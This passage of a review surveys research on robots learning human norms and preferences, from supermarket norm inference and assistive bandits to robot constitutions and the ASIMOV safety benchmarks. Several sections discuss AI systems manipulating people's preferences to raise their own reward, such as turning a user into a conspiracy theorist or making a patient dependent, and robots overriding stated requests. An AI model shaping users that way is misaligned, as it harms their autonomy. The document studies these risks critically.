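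One test of the rule used a simulated supermarket, where a shopper had to find the baskets. The floor had 437 positions, or states. In 349 of them, the shopper was able to enter and had not yet reached its goal. After 1,000 demonstrations, the robot had found an "obligatory" action for 278 of these, or about 80%. That left only a few places where it had to choose between actions, and it completed the task almost every time from the start of its training. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well.

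For comparison, Scheutz and Little ran an IRL program on the same task. The run took about 50 hours and recovered a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and a cost of 1 for each step, much like the reward used to train the demonstrator. They object that this reward contains nothing about norms. However, the state in this test was only the shopper's position. A reward that depends on position alone cannot represent a norm about keeping a polite distance from other shoppers, so we can conclude little from this result about IRL with a richer state.

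The most awkward part of the comparison is the demonstrator, an artificial agent that had learned its behaviour from a reward function that took away 50 points for every norm violation. The supermarket's software detected violations automatically, including some that depended on earlier events. One agent had therefore already learned to behave fairly well from a reward function, with help from these detectors, before the other agent extracted "norms" from its behaviour. The first agent did break norms while learning. On the full shopping task, a reinforcement learner could commit more than 50 violations in one early attempt, and avoiding these is an advantage of the newer method.

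Many of the 278 obligations are also just steps towards the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the robot classes as obligatory may only be the best one available. This error is more likely with a single trained demonstrator, because a trained agent will usually do the same thing in the same place. If there had been more demonstrators, taking different routes, the robot would have classed many of these actions as permitted rather than obligatory.

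The robot can also form more general rules. It compares two complete shopping trips, finds the places they have in common, and records what changed between each of those places and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it derived the rule that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm that the shop will enforce, but getting a basket is only a convenience, since a shopper who wants one carton of milk can carry it. The method gives both the same logical form, so a person would still have to identify which requirements are norms.

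Finally, Scheutz and Little assume that every attempted action succeeds. On a ward, a wheel may slip or a visitor may push the robot aside, leaving it in a position that no demonstrator occupied. The current algorithm marks such a position as forbidden and gives the robot no way out. Scheutz and Little suggest that the robot might use its more general obligations to decide where to go, or try actions until it reaches a familiar position, though trying actions at random would be a poor choice for a robot that has slid halfway through a patient's curtain.

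## When preferences change during the work, or differ between people

The supermarket robot learned from a demonstrator whose reward function never changed. Standard preference learning and the original assistance game also assume that people have fixed preferences. But a new patient on a ward may still be finding out how he likes to sleep there, and the robot may change what he wants from it. The man in the next bed may also want something different.

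### People who are still finding out what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot can help someone who is still learning her own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem about choosing among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm pays out with a probability the player doesn't know, so she has to balance using the best arm so far against trying the others. In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together. Each round has three steps:

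1. The person asks for an arm, based on which arms have paid out before.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot does not see the reward.

If she already knows which arm is best and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can help her easily. It can pull whichever arm she has asked for most often, and on average it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they play.

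The same rule can fail with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose a patient knows he sleeps well on 60% of nights with his usual pillow. He would sleep well on 80% of nights with a wedge pillow, but he doesn't know that. He tries it once, sleeps badly, and goes back to his usual pillow for good. A robot that assumes he knows what he likes will bring the usual pillow every night and treat each request as further evidence that he prefers it. Chan and colleagues proved that this can happen in their model. If the person always asks for the option that has done best so far, and the robot always chooses the one requested most often, they can get stuck on the worse option forever.

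A robot that accounts for the person still learning her preferences can avoid this by having her retry every option at increasingly long intervals. The rest of the time, it gives her the option she asks for most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the share of rounds spent on worse options then falls towards zero, provided that she asks most often for the option with the best record so far.

They also trained robots to help several kinds of simulated people in games with four arms and 50 rounds, where each round gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

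| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays with an arm that paid, switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each arm as often as she thinks it is the best one | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
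| Plays almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed a learner was an expert did more harm than good in four of the five cases. Even under the correct model, there was a small loss with the near-perfect player because the robot was trained with an approximate method.

Someone who learns well alone is not always the easiest person to help. A player who switches arms after every failure does poorly on her own because she never settles on one. With the robot's help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. The robot can tell exactly from her requests whether the last round succeeded, so it can do the learning for her.

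However, the robot earns some of these gains by ignoring what the patient asks for. If he says "the other pillow", the robot may conclude that he slept badly and still bring the same pillow, because it has a better overall record. The model counts only total reward, so it includes no penalty for overriding him. A robot on a ward could suggest the same pillow again and let him decide, though it would then learn more slowly.

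Allowing for learning is also harder when people's strategies are unknown. The first kind of person in the table benefited only from a robot trained for exactly her strategy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) reports more encouraging results. In one test, a simulated learner moved around a grid of 25 squares, and the robot had 25 reward functions to choose from, so it began by giving the true one a 4% probability. After 181 attempts, a robot that treated the learner as an expert still gave the true one barely more than 4%. A robot that allowed for her learning usually did much better, even if its assumptions about how she learned were somewhat wrong.

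Giles and Chan also found that a learner can reveal more than an expert. Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons but gives tea or juice at random, whichever button a patient presses. A patient who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so his choice reveals nothing about which drink he wants. A newcomer who gets tea and presses the same button again probably wanted tea, while one who switches probably wanted juice. The robot can use this evidence only if it knows which patient is the newcomer.

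### Robots that change what they measure

A patient may also come to want something because of the robot. Suppose it learns that he likes breakfast in bed and starts bringing it every day. He stops walking to the day room, gets used to eating alone, and after two weeks would rather not go. In the robot's records, this will look like evidence that it judged his preferences correctly from the start.

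Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that any robot that adapts to its user risks changing that user's preferences. When the robot adjusts its behaviour to suit a preference it has learned, it changes what the person does, and people often form preferences from what they find themselves doing. Franklin and Ashton expect robots to have more influence than screens, citing studies in which people followed health instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet, and changed their answers to agree with a group of robots.

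Those studies are evidence that robots change people's behaviour. The idea that a change in behaviour can also change preferences comes from behavioural science, and Franklin and Ashton overstate it when they claim that any change in behaviour caused by a robot creates new preferences. A nurse who takes the stairs because a robot is blocking the lift may not come to like stairs. But Franklin and Ashton are right that a robot that works better with predictable people has an incentive to make people more predictable.

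*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change too. At each step, the robot's action affects both the next state and the person's next outlook, which includes his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person may then score the same event differently before and after his outlook changes, so the designer has to choose which score the robot should use.

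### Which self should count

Suppose a patient recovering from an operation has started to dress himself. Each morning the robot can stand back or dress him. If it dresses him, by the next morning he has got used to help. If it stands back, by the next morning he wants to manage alone. He scores the robot's actions like this:

| | When he wants to manage alone | When he has got used to help |
|---|---|---|
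| Robot stands back | +2 | −1 |
| Robot dresses him | −3 | +4 |

At first he wants to manage alone. Over seven mornings, the totals depend on whose scores the robot adds up:

| Whose scores count | Stands back every day | Dresses him every day |
|---|---|---|
| The patient as he is each morning | 14 | 21 |
| The patient as he is at the end | 14 | 28 |
| The patient as he was at the start | 14 | −21 |
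| The patient as he would have been without the robot | 14 | −21 |

If the robot counts each morning by the score he gives it at the time, it should dress him, because the six later mornings at +4 outweigh the first at −3. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first exposure at −100 and every later one at +100, so over three or more steps the system gets the highest total score by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

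If the robot uses the patient's final scores, it has even more reason to influence him. Dressing him is then the best choice even if the robot plans for only one morning, because he will later score it +4 instead of +2. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons is similar, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

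His initial scores protect his independence here only because of when the robot learned them. If it had learned them just after the operation, when he was used to help, it would score a week of dressing him at 28 and a week of standing back at −7. It would keep dressing him, and asking him again would not reveal a problem because he would still be used to help.

Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead a robot to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

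So far, the robot seems to do better by leaving the patient's outlook alone. But the same numbers fit a patient who is afraid to walk after a fall. While he is afraid, he scores a day in bed at +2 and being coaxed to walk at −3. Once he has walked he is confident, and scores walking at +4 and staying in bed at −1. A day in bed brings the fear back. Most people would want this robot to change him. A robot that used his current or final scores would get him walking, while one that used his initial scores, or those he would have had without the robot, would leave him in bed. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's case with different stories, which change people's views about whether the influence is acceptable even though the mathematics stays the same.

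They compare eight objectives in all. The other four also run into trouble with these two patients:

- **Forbid influence.** The robot may use only policies that leave his outlook to develop as it would have done without the robot. It stands back in both stories, so the frightened patient stays in bed.
- **Look only one step ahead.** The robot stands back if he wants to manage alone, and never coaxes the frightened patient. If he is already used to help, it goes on dressing him, since +4 beats −1.
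- **Choose one self as the authority.** A designer who picked the independent self in one story and the confident self in the other would get good results in both, but she would have settled the ethical question herself.
- **Act only where every self agrees.** The robot may depart from doing nothing only if none of the patient's possible selves would be worse off by its own scores. Each morning of help costs one self 5 points and gives the other 5, so the robot does nothing in either story.

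The last objective would still let the robot fetch his glasses, or change his outlook in a way that all his selves welcomed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives can either encourage bad influence or make a system too cautious to be very useful. Their examples show that these failures are possible, but not how common they would be.

Shortening the robot's planning horizon helps in some cases. By the patient's current scores, dressing him totals 5 against 6 for standing back over three mornings, and 9 against 8 over four, so a robot that planned only three mornings ahead would stand back. But a short horizon can also make a system ignore later harm. A system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, even though they trust it less afterwards.

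Adding the person's outlook to the state does not solve the problem either, even though adding memory helped a robot remember which bed it had left. A robot that knew whether he was used to being helped could better predict his responses, including what would change his outlook. But its designer would still have to decide whose scores to add up.

### A question that weakened a norm

Robots may also influence what people think is permissible. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied robots that ask for clarification. When an instruction is ambiguous, many dialogue systems ask which meaning the speaker intended before checking whether the robot ought to obey. For example, if someone says "punch Sean", the robot asks which Sean. The question implies that the robot might punch someone, even if it never would.

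Participants recruited online watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. In the first video, Pepper said that an experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought Pepper would consider it.

Next, half of the participants saw a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to inspect the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Everyone then answered the same two questions again. Jackson and Williams found that asking which computer to knock over gave participants a false impression of the robot's moral intentions and weakened their own view of the norm in that setting.

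The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause, because participants who heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over had also heard a person order it to do so, and may have assumed that she had a good reason. A group that saw Pepper refuse the same order would help separate the effects of the order and the question. Participants also judged only what the robot may do, immediately after a short video, so the experiment doesn't show that they became more willing to damage equipment themselves.

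The result agrees with earlier studies by Jackson and Williams, in which participants only read such conversations. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), a later paper from the same group, treats the effect as established based on these studies. Repeating the finding with videos makes it more convincing, but repetition by the same group is weaker support than independent replication. The 2020 paper also warns that people may dislike a robot that enforces a norm too harshly, so a blunt refusal has a drawback too.

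If the effect also occurs on wards, it matters for robots that learn norms. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to take a patient's phone away and the robot asks, "The black one or the white one?" Staff who hear this may start to object less when someone takes a patient's belongings. A robot that estimates norms from people's objections would then infer that staff care less about belongings, without accounting for its own part in the change.

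### Two people and one handover

Even if nobody's preferences change, people sharing a robot may want different things. Suppose it hands tools to two coworkers. One likes to receive them 40 cm from her body, and the other prefers 100 cm. A robot that treats all their corrections as coming from one person will settle on about 70 cm, which suits neither of them if each is comfortable only within 20 cm of the distance she prefers.

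The robot would also misread the disagreement. Each woman may be very consistent, but their combined corrections look like those of one indecisive person, so the robot may infer that the distance hardly matters to that person.

Whether 70 cm is even a reasonable compromise depends on how the robot measures discomfort:

| Handover distance | Sum of squared errors | Sum of errors | Coworkers within 20 cm |
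|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 3,600 | 60 cm | 1 |
| 70 cm | 1,800 | 60 cm | 0 |
| 100 cm | 3,600 | 60 cm | 1 |

Many fitting methods minimise squared errors, which favours 70 cm. Adding up the unsquared errors gives no reason to prefer any of the three options, and counting comfortable people makes 70 cm the worst. By choosing a method, the designer has therefore chosen how to compare people's discomfort, perhaps without noticing.

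The robot can solve this case easily by recognising who is taking the tool and using the distance that person prefers. It needs a compromise only when one setting must serve both people, such as its speed in the aisle between them.

### Disagreements with no midpoint

Other disagreements can't be settled by adding up preferences. Suppose three members of staff want the robot to lift a patient out of bed now so that they can change the sheets, and he refuses. If lifting him is worth 3 points to each of them and −6 to him, the total is +3 and the robot lifts him. If his refusal counted as −20, the robot would leave him in bed when three members of staff wanted him moved, but would lift him when seven did. The robot should need his consent however many people would find it convenient to move him, and giving his refusal a larger weight does not make consent a requirement.

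A person's role can also determine whether the robot should grant a request. If a nurse and a visitor both ask for a patient's chart, the nurse is allowed to see it because of her job, and the visitor is not, however much he wants to. Rights can also mean that some preferences should not count at all. If a patient is making a private phone call, his neighbour's wish to listen in should not count even slightly in favour of playing the call over a loudspeaker.

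A robot often can't tell from behaviour which sort of disagreement it faces. Someone who pushes its arm away may mean "a little further off" or "you may not touch me". If the robot mistook the second for the first, it would try again from 10 cm further back.

### Learning norms from a whole group

A group can also provide evidence that one person cannot. A nurse who washes her hands at the door of the ward may just be following a habit. If a porter and a physiotherapist also stop to wash, although both are in a hurry, a norm becomes more likely. Suppose each would wash 90% of the time if the ward had this norm and 20% of the time otherwise, and the robot initially gives the norm a 10% chance. Seeing one person wash raises this to 33%, and seeing all three raises it to 91% if their habits are otherwise unrelated.

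In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that learn norms this way. Each agent assumes that the others have their own desires but mostly follow the same norms. It considers a list of possible norms and uses planning to predict what another agent would do under each one. A norm becomes more probable when the others behave as predicted, especially when following it conflicts with their own desires. To save computation, the agent updates the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force.

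The experiment used a simulated world where apples grow in orchards and pollution slowly builds up in a nearby river, which slows the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory and cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps and had 68 possible norms to consider.

It learned most of the real norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn by trial and error can need millions. But it also accepted many false ones:

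| Norms in force | Share of real norms it learned | Share of accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

Some of the mistakes were harmless because the candidate rules overlapped. An agent that believes it must clean a river that is 30% polluted may also accept a rule about one that is 40% polluted. Among the more serious ones, the learning agent concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the other agents had never let it get that dirty. A robot on a hospital ward could similarly mistake an unused treatment room for a forbidden one.

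The learner also did not detect a real duty. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the learner treated a duty that was hard to fulfil as one that didn't exist. Counting the chase as an attempt to pay might have helped, just as a failed reach for a glass can show that a patient is thirsty.

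In another test, which resembled staff turnover, agents had limited lifespans and were replaced by newcomers that knew no norms. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties tended to disappear even when they lived for 600. Newcomers could learn prohibitions from everyone, but the duties of a role only from the few agents who held it. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through.

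Three agents that began without any norms came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. Each agent tried out possible norms, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the norms were real. Several robots on a ward could invent rules in the same way if they learned from one another's behaviour. Designers could reduce the risk by having the robots learn only from people, although people may already have adapted to the robots.

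These results come from simulated agents that could see everything the others did. They support learning norms from groups, but a robot that inferred two false norms for every real one would be a nuisance on a ward. A robot would also need to know which people belonged to the same community, since staff and visitors may follow different norms.

### When the group itself changes

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) set out a research programme for groups whose members and values change. They call a system of people and artificial agents balanced when its norms fit its members' values. The balance may not last, because people join and leave, circumstances change, and some people discover what they value only when they have to act on it. For example, a hospital ward might lose its balance when a new patient needs silence at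 an hour when everyone else expects conversation.

They want systems to measure this mismatch from signs such as repeated rule-breaking, complaints and loss of trust, and to keep minority values visible when combining the results. They also warn that norms can change too quickly for people to coordinate or too slowly to stay relevant.

A mismatch can shrink when the organisation revises its norms or when its members revise their values. Ajmeri and colleagues want to support both, and suggest that artificial agents' objectives could include measures of mismatch. But a robot rewarded for reducing mismatch could succeed by getting patients to stop minding a bad rule, much as the other robot succeeded by getting a patient used to being dressed. Ajmeri and colleagues want people to stay involved and keep their autonomy, but have not yet worked out a method to ensure this.

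### What a richer model still takes as given

Supporters of preference learning can reply that these problems call for better models. A robot could represent people as learners, predict its own influence on them, keep a separate reward function for each person, and infer the norms they share. Simulations by Chan and colleagues and by Giles and Chan support representing people as learners, and those by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give some support to inferring shared norms. Such a robot would avoid many of the mistakes described here, including the 70 cm handover.

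But its designer would still need to decide which influence was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system already knew every reward function a person might have and how each action would move the person from one to another. Even then, they found no objective that worked well in every case. More data about the patient would therefore not settle whether the robot should dress him, although it might show that the robot had estimated his scores incorrectly.

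To judge whether the robot has influenced a patient, the designer also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare a person with who they would have become if the system had done nothing, but admit that this can be hard to define. If the robot replaced a care assistant who encouraged patients to walk, the baseline might be the patient's life with that assistant or with nobody. When several people are involved, the designer must also decide whose refusal counts as a veto and how to compare the remaining preferences.

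She could let the patient make some of these decisions himself. Before the operation, he might tell the robot to keep coaxing him to walk even if he complains. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to record a person's wishes about how their own wishes should change, and they suggest adding one. This would help whenever the patient still agreed with his instruction. But they also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order some. If the patient tells the robot to stop coaxing him, his earlier instruction does not settle which request it should follow.

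## Exceptions and unfamiliar situations

A patient who tells a robot to keep coaxing him to walk, even if he complains, does not want it to continue if he breaks his ankle. He doesn't say so because any competent person would know it. Norms have unstated limits too, and Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that robots cannot learn them from behaviour and feedback alone. They define the spirit of a norm as the unstated purpose and limits by which a competent person judges when and how it applies. A driver who understands the rule about red lights will go through one if a police officer waves her on, and will not wait indefinitely at a light that is stuck.

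Engineers now control many robots with large models trained on text as well as behaviour. That text includes much about norms and the reasons for them, so the argument needs testing on these robots too.

### Following the letter

People can obey a norm's wording and still defeat its purpose. In one of Arnold and Scheutz's examples, a moderator asks a frequent interrupter to stop talking so that someone else can finish. When she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed together. He has done what she asked, but everyone will think he is rude. A shopper who brings twelve giant cases of bottles to the "12 items or less" lane also follows the rule as written.

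People rarely punish someone for following a norm too literally. They roll their eyes or trust the person a little less, which makes the purpose of a norm hard to learn from disapproval. If a robot announces itself loudly at every door at three in the morning, a nurse may only sigh, and the robot cannot easily tell why.

A designer could write an exception for each case she thinks of, but those exceptions can have exceptions too. Two adults telling crude jokes should stop when they walk into an elementary school, though perhaps not if they are there to repair it during the summer holidays. The reason for the norm, that children should not hear such language, explains both cases. More precise wording can also make a norm work worse. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that anyone would gain from defining the boundary between a shop and the street to the inch.

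### A shop, a crosswalk and a hospital corridor

In a grocery store, a cleaning robot may have to stop work during a fire alarm to keep the way out clear. It must also detect where its norms stop applying, for example at the checkouts. Purposes such as fairness are harder to handle. If staff let one customer go to the front of the queue, the others may expect the same favour, and a robot that has learned only that people may sometimes skip the queue will not predict their annoyance.

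The crosswalk case is a real incident from Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot stopped at a kerb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, and blocked a person in a wheelchair trying to cross. Waiting at the kerb normally keeps everyone safe, but here it blocked the person's only way off the road. The incident is good evidence that the problem is real, but not that learning causes it, since a robot with hand-written rules could have stopped in the same place.

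A visitor in a hospital corridor may greet a robot that is delivering supplies and ask it for directions. People expect the robot to answer, but not while standing in the middle of a busy corridor. Similarly, a robot should avoid frightening children, but it should not start a game with a child while other people are trying to reach their appointments.

### One norm, many forms

Arnold and Scheutz compare norms to mental states as the philosopher Hilary Putnam described them. Putnam argued that animals with very different bodies could all be in pain, so pain cannot be identical to any one physical state. Similarly, shoppers who pay at a counter, at a self-checkout machine, or at a table that a clerk has set up outside can all be following the norm of paying before they leave. These situations overlap in various ways but may have no single feature in common. A robot that looks for a feature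 present in every case will therefore not find the norm.

Norms can also change what counts as the same context. When an ambulance crew enters a library, they may talk, and readers make way for them. If the crew then carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop, people there also make way, so the same emergency norms briefly apply in all three places. But an electrician making a critical repair in the utility room should keep working, because her work also protects people.

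This objection works well against a reward function built from a short list of hand-picked features, but less well against neural networks, which can learn categories whose members share no single feature. A network trained on enough pictures can recognise chairs with four legs, one leg or none. But it may rely on the wrong similarities. For example, a robot that has only seen people pay indoors might treat the clerk's outdoor table as part of the street.

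### The pedestrian and the truck

Suppose a robot has never seen anyone push a pedestrian, because people generally shouldn't. A distracted woman steps in front of a fast-moving truck. The robot ought to push her clear, since a bruise is much better than being run over. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot trained by IRL would not push her, even if it had seen people push one another in other settings. Its reward function would typically not account for whether she escaped harm.

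Whether they are right depends on the features in the reward function. Say that pushing someone costs 10 points, being hit by a truck costs 1,000, and the truck will hit the woman with a probability of 90% unless the robot pushes her. The expected values are then:

| What the reward function covers | Stand still | Push her clear |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing only | 0 | −10 |
| Pushing and injury | −900 | −10 |

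A robot whose reward function penalizes injury will push a person out of the path of a truck, even if it has never seen anyone do so. It can also handle the exception that Arnold and Scheutz add, in which the scene is part of a film. If the robot knows that the truck will stop in time, standing still has a reward of 0, so the robot does not push the person.

With the same numbers, the robot would also push anyone whose chance of being hit was above 1%, which could include many people crossing a busy road. The designer would have to add a penalty for frightening or interfering with people, and then perhaps other penalties. Arnold and Scheutz note that it is unclear how far along a chain of consequences the reward function would have to reach. Their example shows that a robot can watch a lot of good behaviour without learning what the behaviour is for, but it does not prove that a reward function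 cannot represent a norm's purpose.

### What feedback on examples can teach

A designer could use a language model to generate thousands of situations, have people compare possible actions in each, and train a reward model on their answers. Companies already improve chatbots this way. Arnold and Scheutz expect the method would improve a robot's behaviour too, but only incrementally.

One question is how many examples a robot would need to learn a norm such as "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect". If ten yes-or-no circumstances could affect the right answer, there are 1,024 combinations, and with twenty there are more than a million. A reward model does not need to be trained on every combination, because it generalises from its training examples. But nobody knows which combinations can safely be left out, and a sample is likely to miss unusual exceptions.

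Comparisons are also a poor way to teach that something is wrong. In the noisy-choice model, only the difference in value matters, so a person chooses between actions worth −95 and −96 points just as she would between actions worth 5 and 4. Suppose a patient refuses to be washed, and people compare a robot that pulls his blanket off quickly with one that does it slowly. They will probably prefer the slow robot, but their answers do not show that both robots should have left him covered.

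Designers can partly fix this by including "leave him covered" among the options. They could also ask people to give each action a moral score, but Arnold and Scheutz expect the scores to vary too much to reveal a clear preference. When norms conflict, people often disagree about how to interpret the circumstances and settle the matter by arguing from principles, which a single score doesn't capture. This is a plausible reason to expect slow progress, but it is not an experimental result and sets no limit on how far many small improvements could go.

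### Learning the context first

Arnold and Scheutz want a robot to divide the work into four steps, which may overlap:

1. Learn which situations belong to the same context.
2. Learn the norms for that context and store them explicitly.
3. Learn which of them to follow when it cannot follow them all.
4. Learn which of the remaining actions best achieves its goals.

Their example is asking for directions. People do this in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the phone, so a robot couldn't identify the context by its surroundings. In each case, one person wants to know the way and another may be able to tell them. The robot could start with a detailed description of the first case it met and drop details as it met others, or it could ask someone what counts as asking for directions.

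The main norm is to give directions if one knows them. Exceptions include a stranger asking the way to one's own home, a robber looking for the exit, and a question whispered in a theatre. Other norms may add duties, such as writing the directions down for someone who is hard of hearing. On a hospital ward, a patient may not want visitors to be told where to find them.

Arnold and Scheutz consider the fourth step solved, although some of the Pac-Man agents' failures to learn conflicting norms suggest it isn't. They call the other three open problems. Scheutz and Little later attempted the second with a supermarket robot, using very simple norms. Arnold and Scheutz leave open how the robot should represent contexts and norms, but mention ordinary language, encoded as lists of numbers, as one possibility. Language models already represent text that way, so they could be part of this plan.

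### Robots trained on text

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on text and images that can answer questions about a picture. Its training text contains explanations of norms as well as descriptions of people following them. A robot that learns only by watching a library may never see an ambulance crew arrive, but many people have written that saving a life matters more than silence. On one reading, such text supplies the concepts Arnold and Scheutz say are missing, so a robot can learn a norm's purpose from data.

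To use those concepts on a ward, a robot must be able to judge a scene described to it, judge a scene it sees, and act on its judgment in time. Researchers have tested the first ability most thoroughly, using written scenes.

The best-known tests are the ASIMOV benchmarks, which take their name from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, wanted to cover the many common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They drew on three sources:

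- **Altered photographs.** A model took ordinary pictures of homes and offices and proposed a change that would create a danger, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. Another model edited the picture, and the first then wrote contexts and instructions to go with it.
- **Hospital injury reports.** A model turned records from American emergency departments into short scenes, such as a man slicing carrots who is told to forget about the guard on the slicer.
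- **Dilemmas.** Models wrote questions about conflicting goals, some of them based on science fiction.

The contexts test whether a model can recognise an exception. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. The model judged whether each instruction was undesirable, and the researchers compared its answers with 1,140 human labels.

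Without any added rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time. On the injury scenes alone, it and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90%. Nobody had shown these models the right answer for a man with a carrot slicer, or given them a rule about it. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result is strong evidence against the claim that only a system with explicit norms can judge cases it has not seen.

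### Constitutions and their amendments

Sermanet and colleagues also gave the model a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of its instructions. They generated most of the constitutions automatically. A model wrote rules to prevent the dangers in the altered photographs, and a program combined these rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.

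They then looked for exceptions with a method they call auto-amending. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot from injuring a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amendment allows the robot to act if doing so minimises harm.

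The researchers tested each constitution twice. In the second test, the model had to play an adversary that treats good as bad and bad as good, but still strictly follows any constitution it has. This shows how much of the guidance comes from the constitution and how much from the model.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Agreement with people, normal test | Agreement with people, adversary test |
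|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' top result, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the last row. In the normal test, the best of these constitutions scored only 4.1 points higher than using no constitution. Even that comparison is uneven, because a model with a constitution judged whether an instruction broke the rules, while the model without one judged the vaguer question of whether it was undesirable. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, so the best score is probably partly due to luck.

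A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal test, almost as high as the longest constitutions. It doesn't mention stoves or chainsaws, so the model must have supplied nearly all the detail from its training. A short statement of purpose may therefore be enough for a model with good judgment. Detailed rules mattered far more in the adversary test, because a model can follow a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of good or bad.

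Adding exceptions through amendments improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws perform worse in both tests, perhaps because "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgment than "do not injure". The best constitution also grew to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A ward manager could look up a single rule in it but could hardly check the whole document, so it loses much of the readability that makes explicit norms attractive. A constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters did nearly as well, averaging 82.3% over the two tests.

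Some rules suit one place but not another. Under one rule the system generated, the robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. This would stop a household robot from doing much, though Sermanet and colleagues think a healthcare facility might want it. They recommend that people review and edit every constitution for the place where the robot will work, and say that no constitution can cover every case without common sense.

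### When the robot has to look

A written scene gives a model some of what a robot would have to find out for itself. In one test item, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model only has to recognise the danger of poisoning, but a robot in the room would first have to notice that the child was chewing something and work out what it was.

Sermanet and colleagues tested their system on live video calls. With a knife and a banana on the table, it correctly allowed a user to cut the banana, and it refused when a hand lay on the board instead. On another occasion it refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, a rule it applied too literally. It also refused to let someone cut an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing, which the researchers consider a moral question on which people disagree. These examples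 show that the system can sometimes judge live scenes correctly, but not how often it does so.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured the difference between text and other material more carefully. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has 319 written scenes, 287 videos and 164 images paired with physical limits, such as a maximum load. A video model generated the clips, which last five to ten seconds and show how a safe situation might become dangerous. The results are for leading models of September 2025:

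| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the most likely injury | Written scene | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | Written scene and action | 74% correct, top models |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Video | Within half a second in 56% of clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | Image and written limits | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

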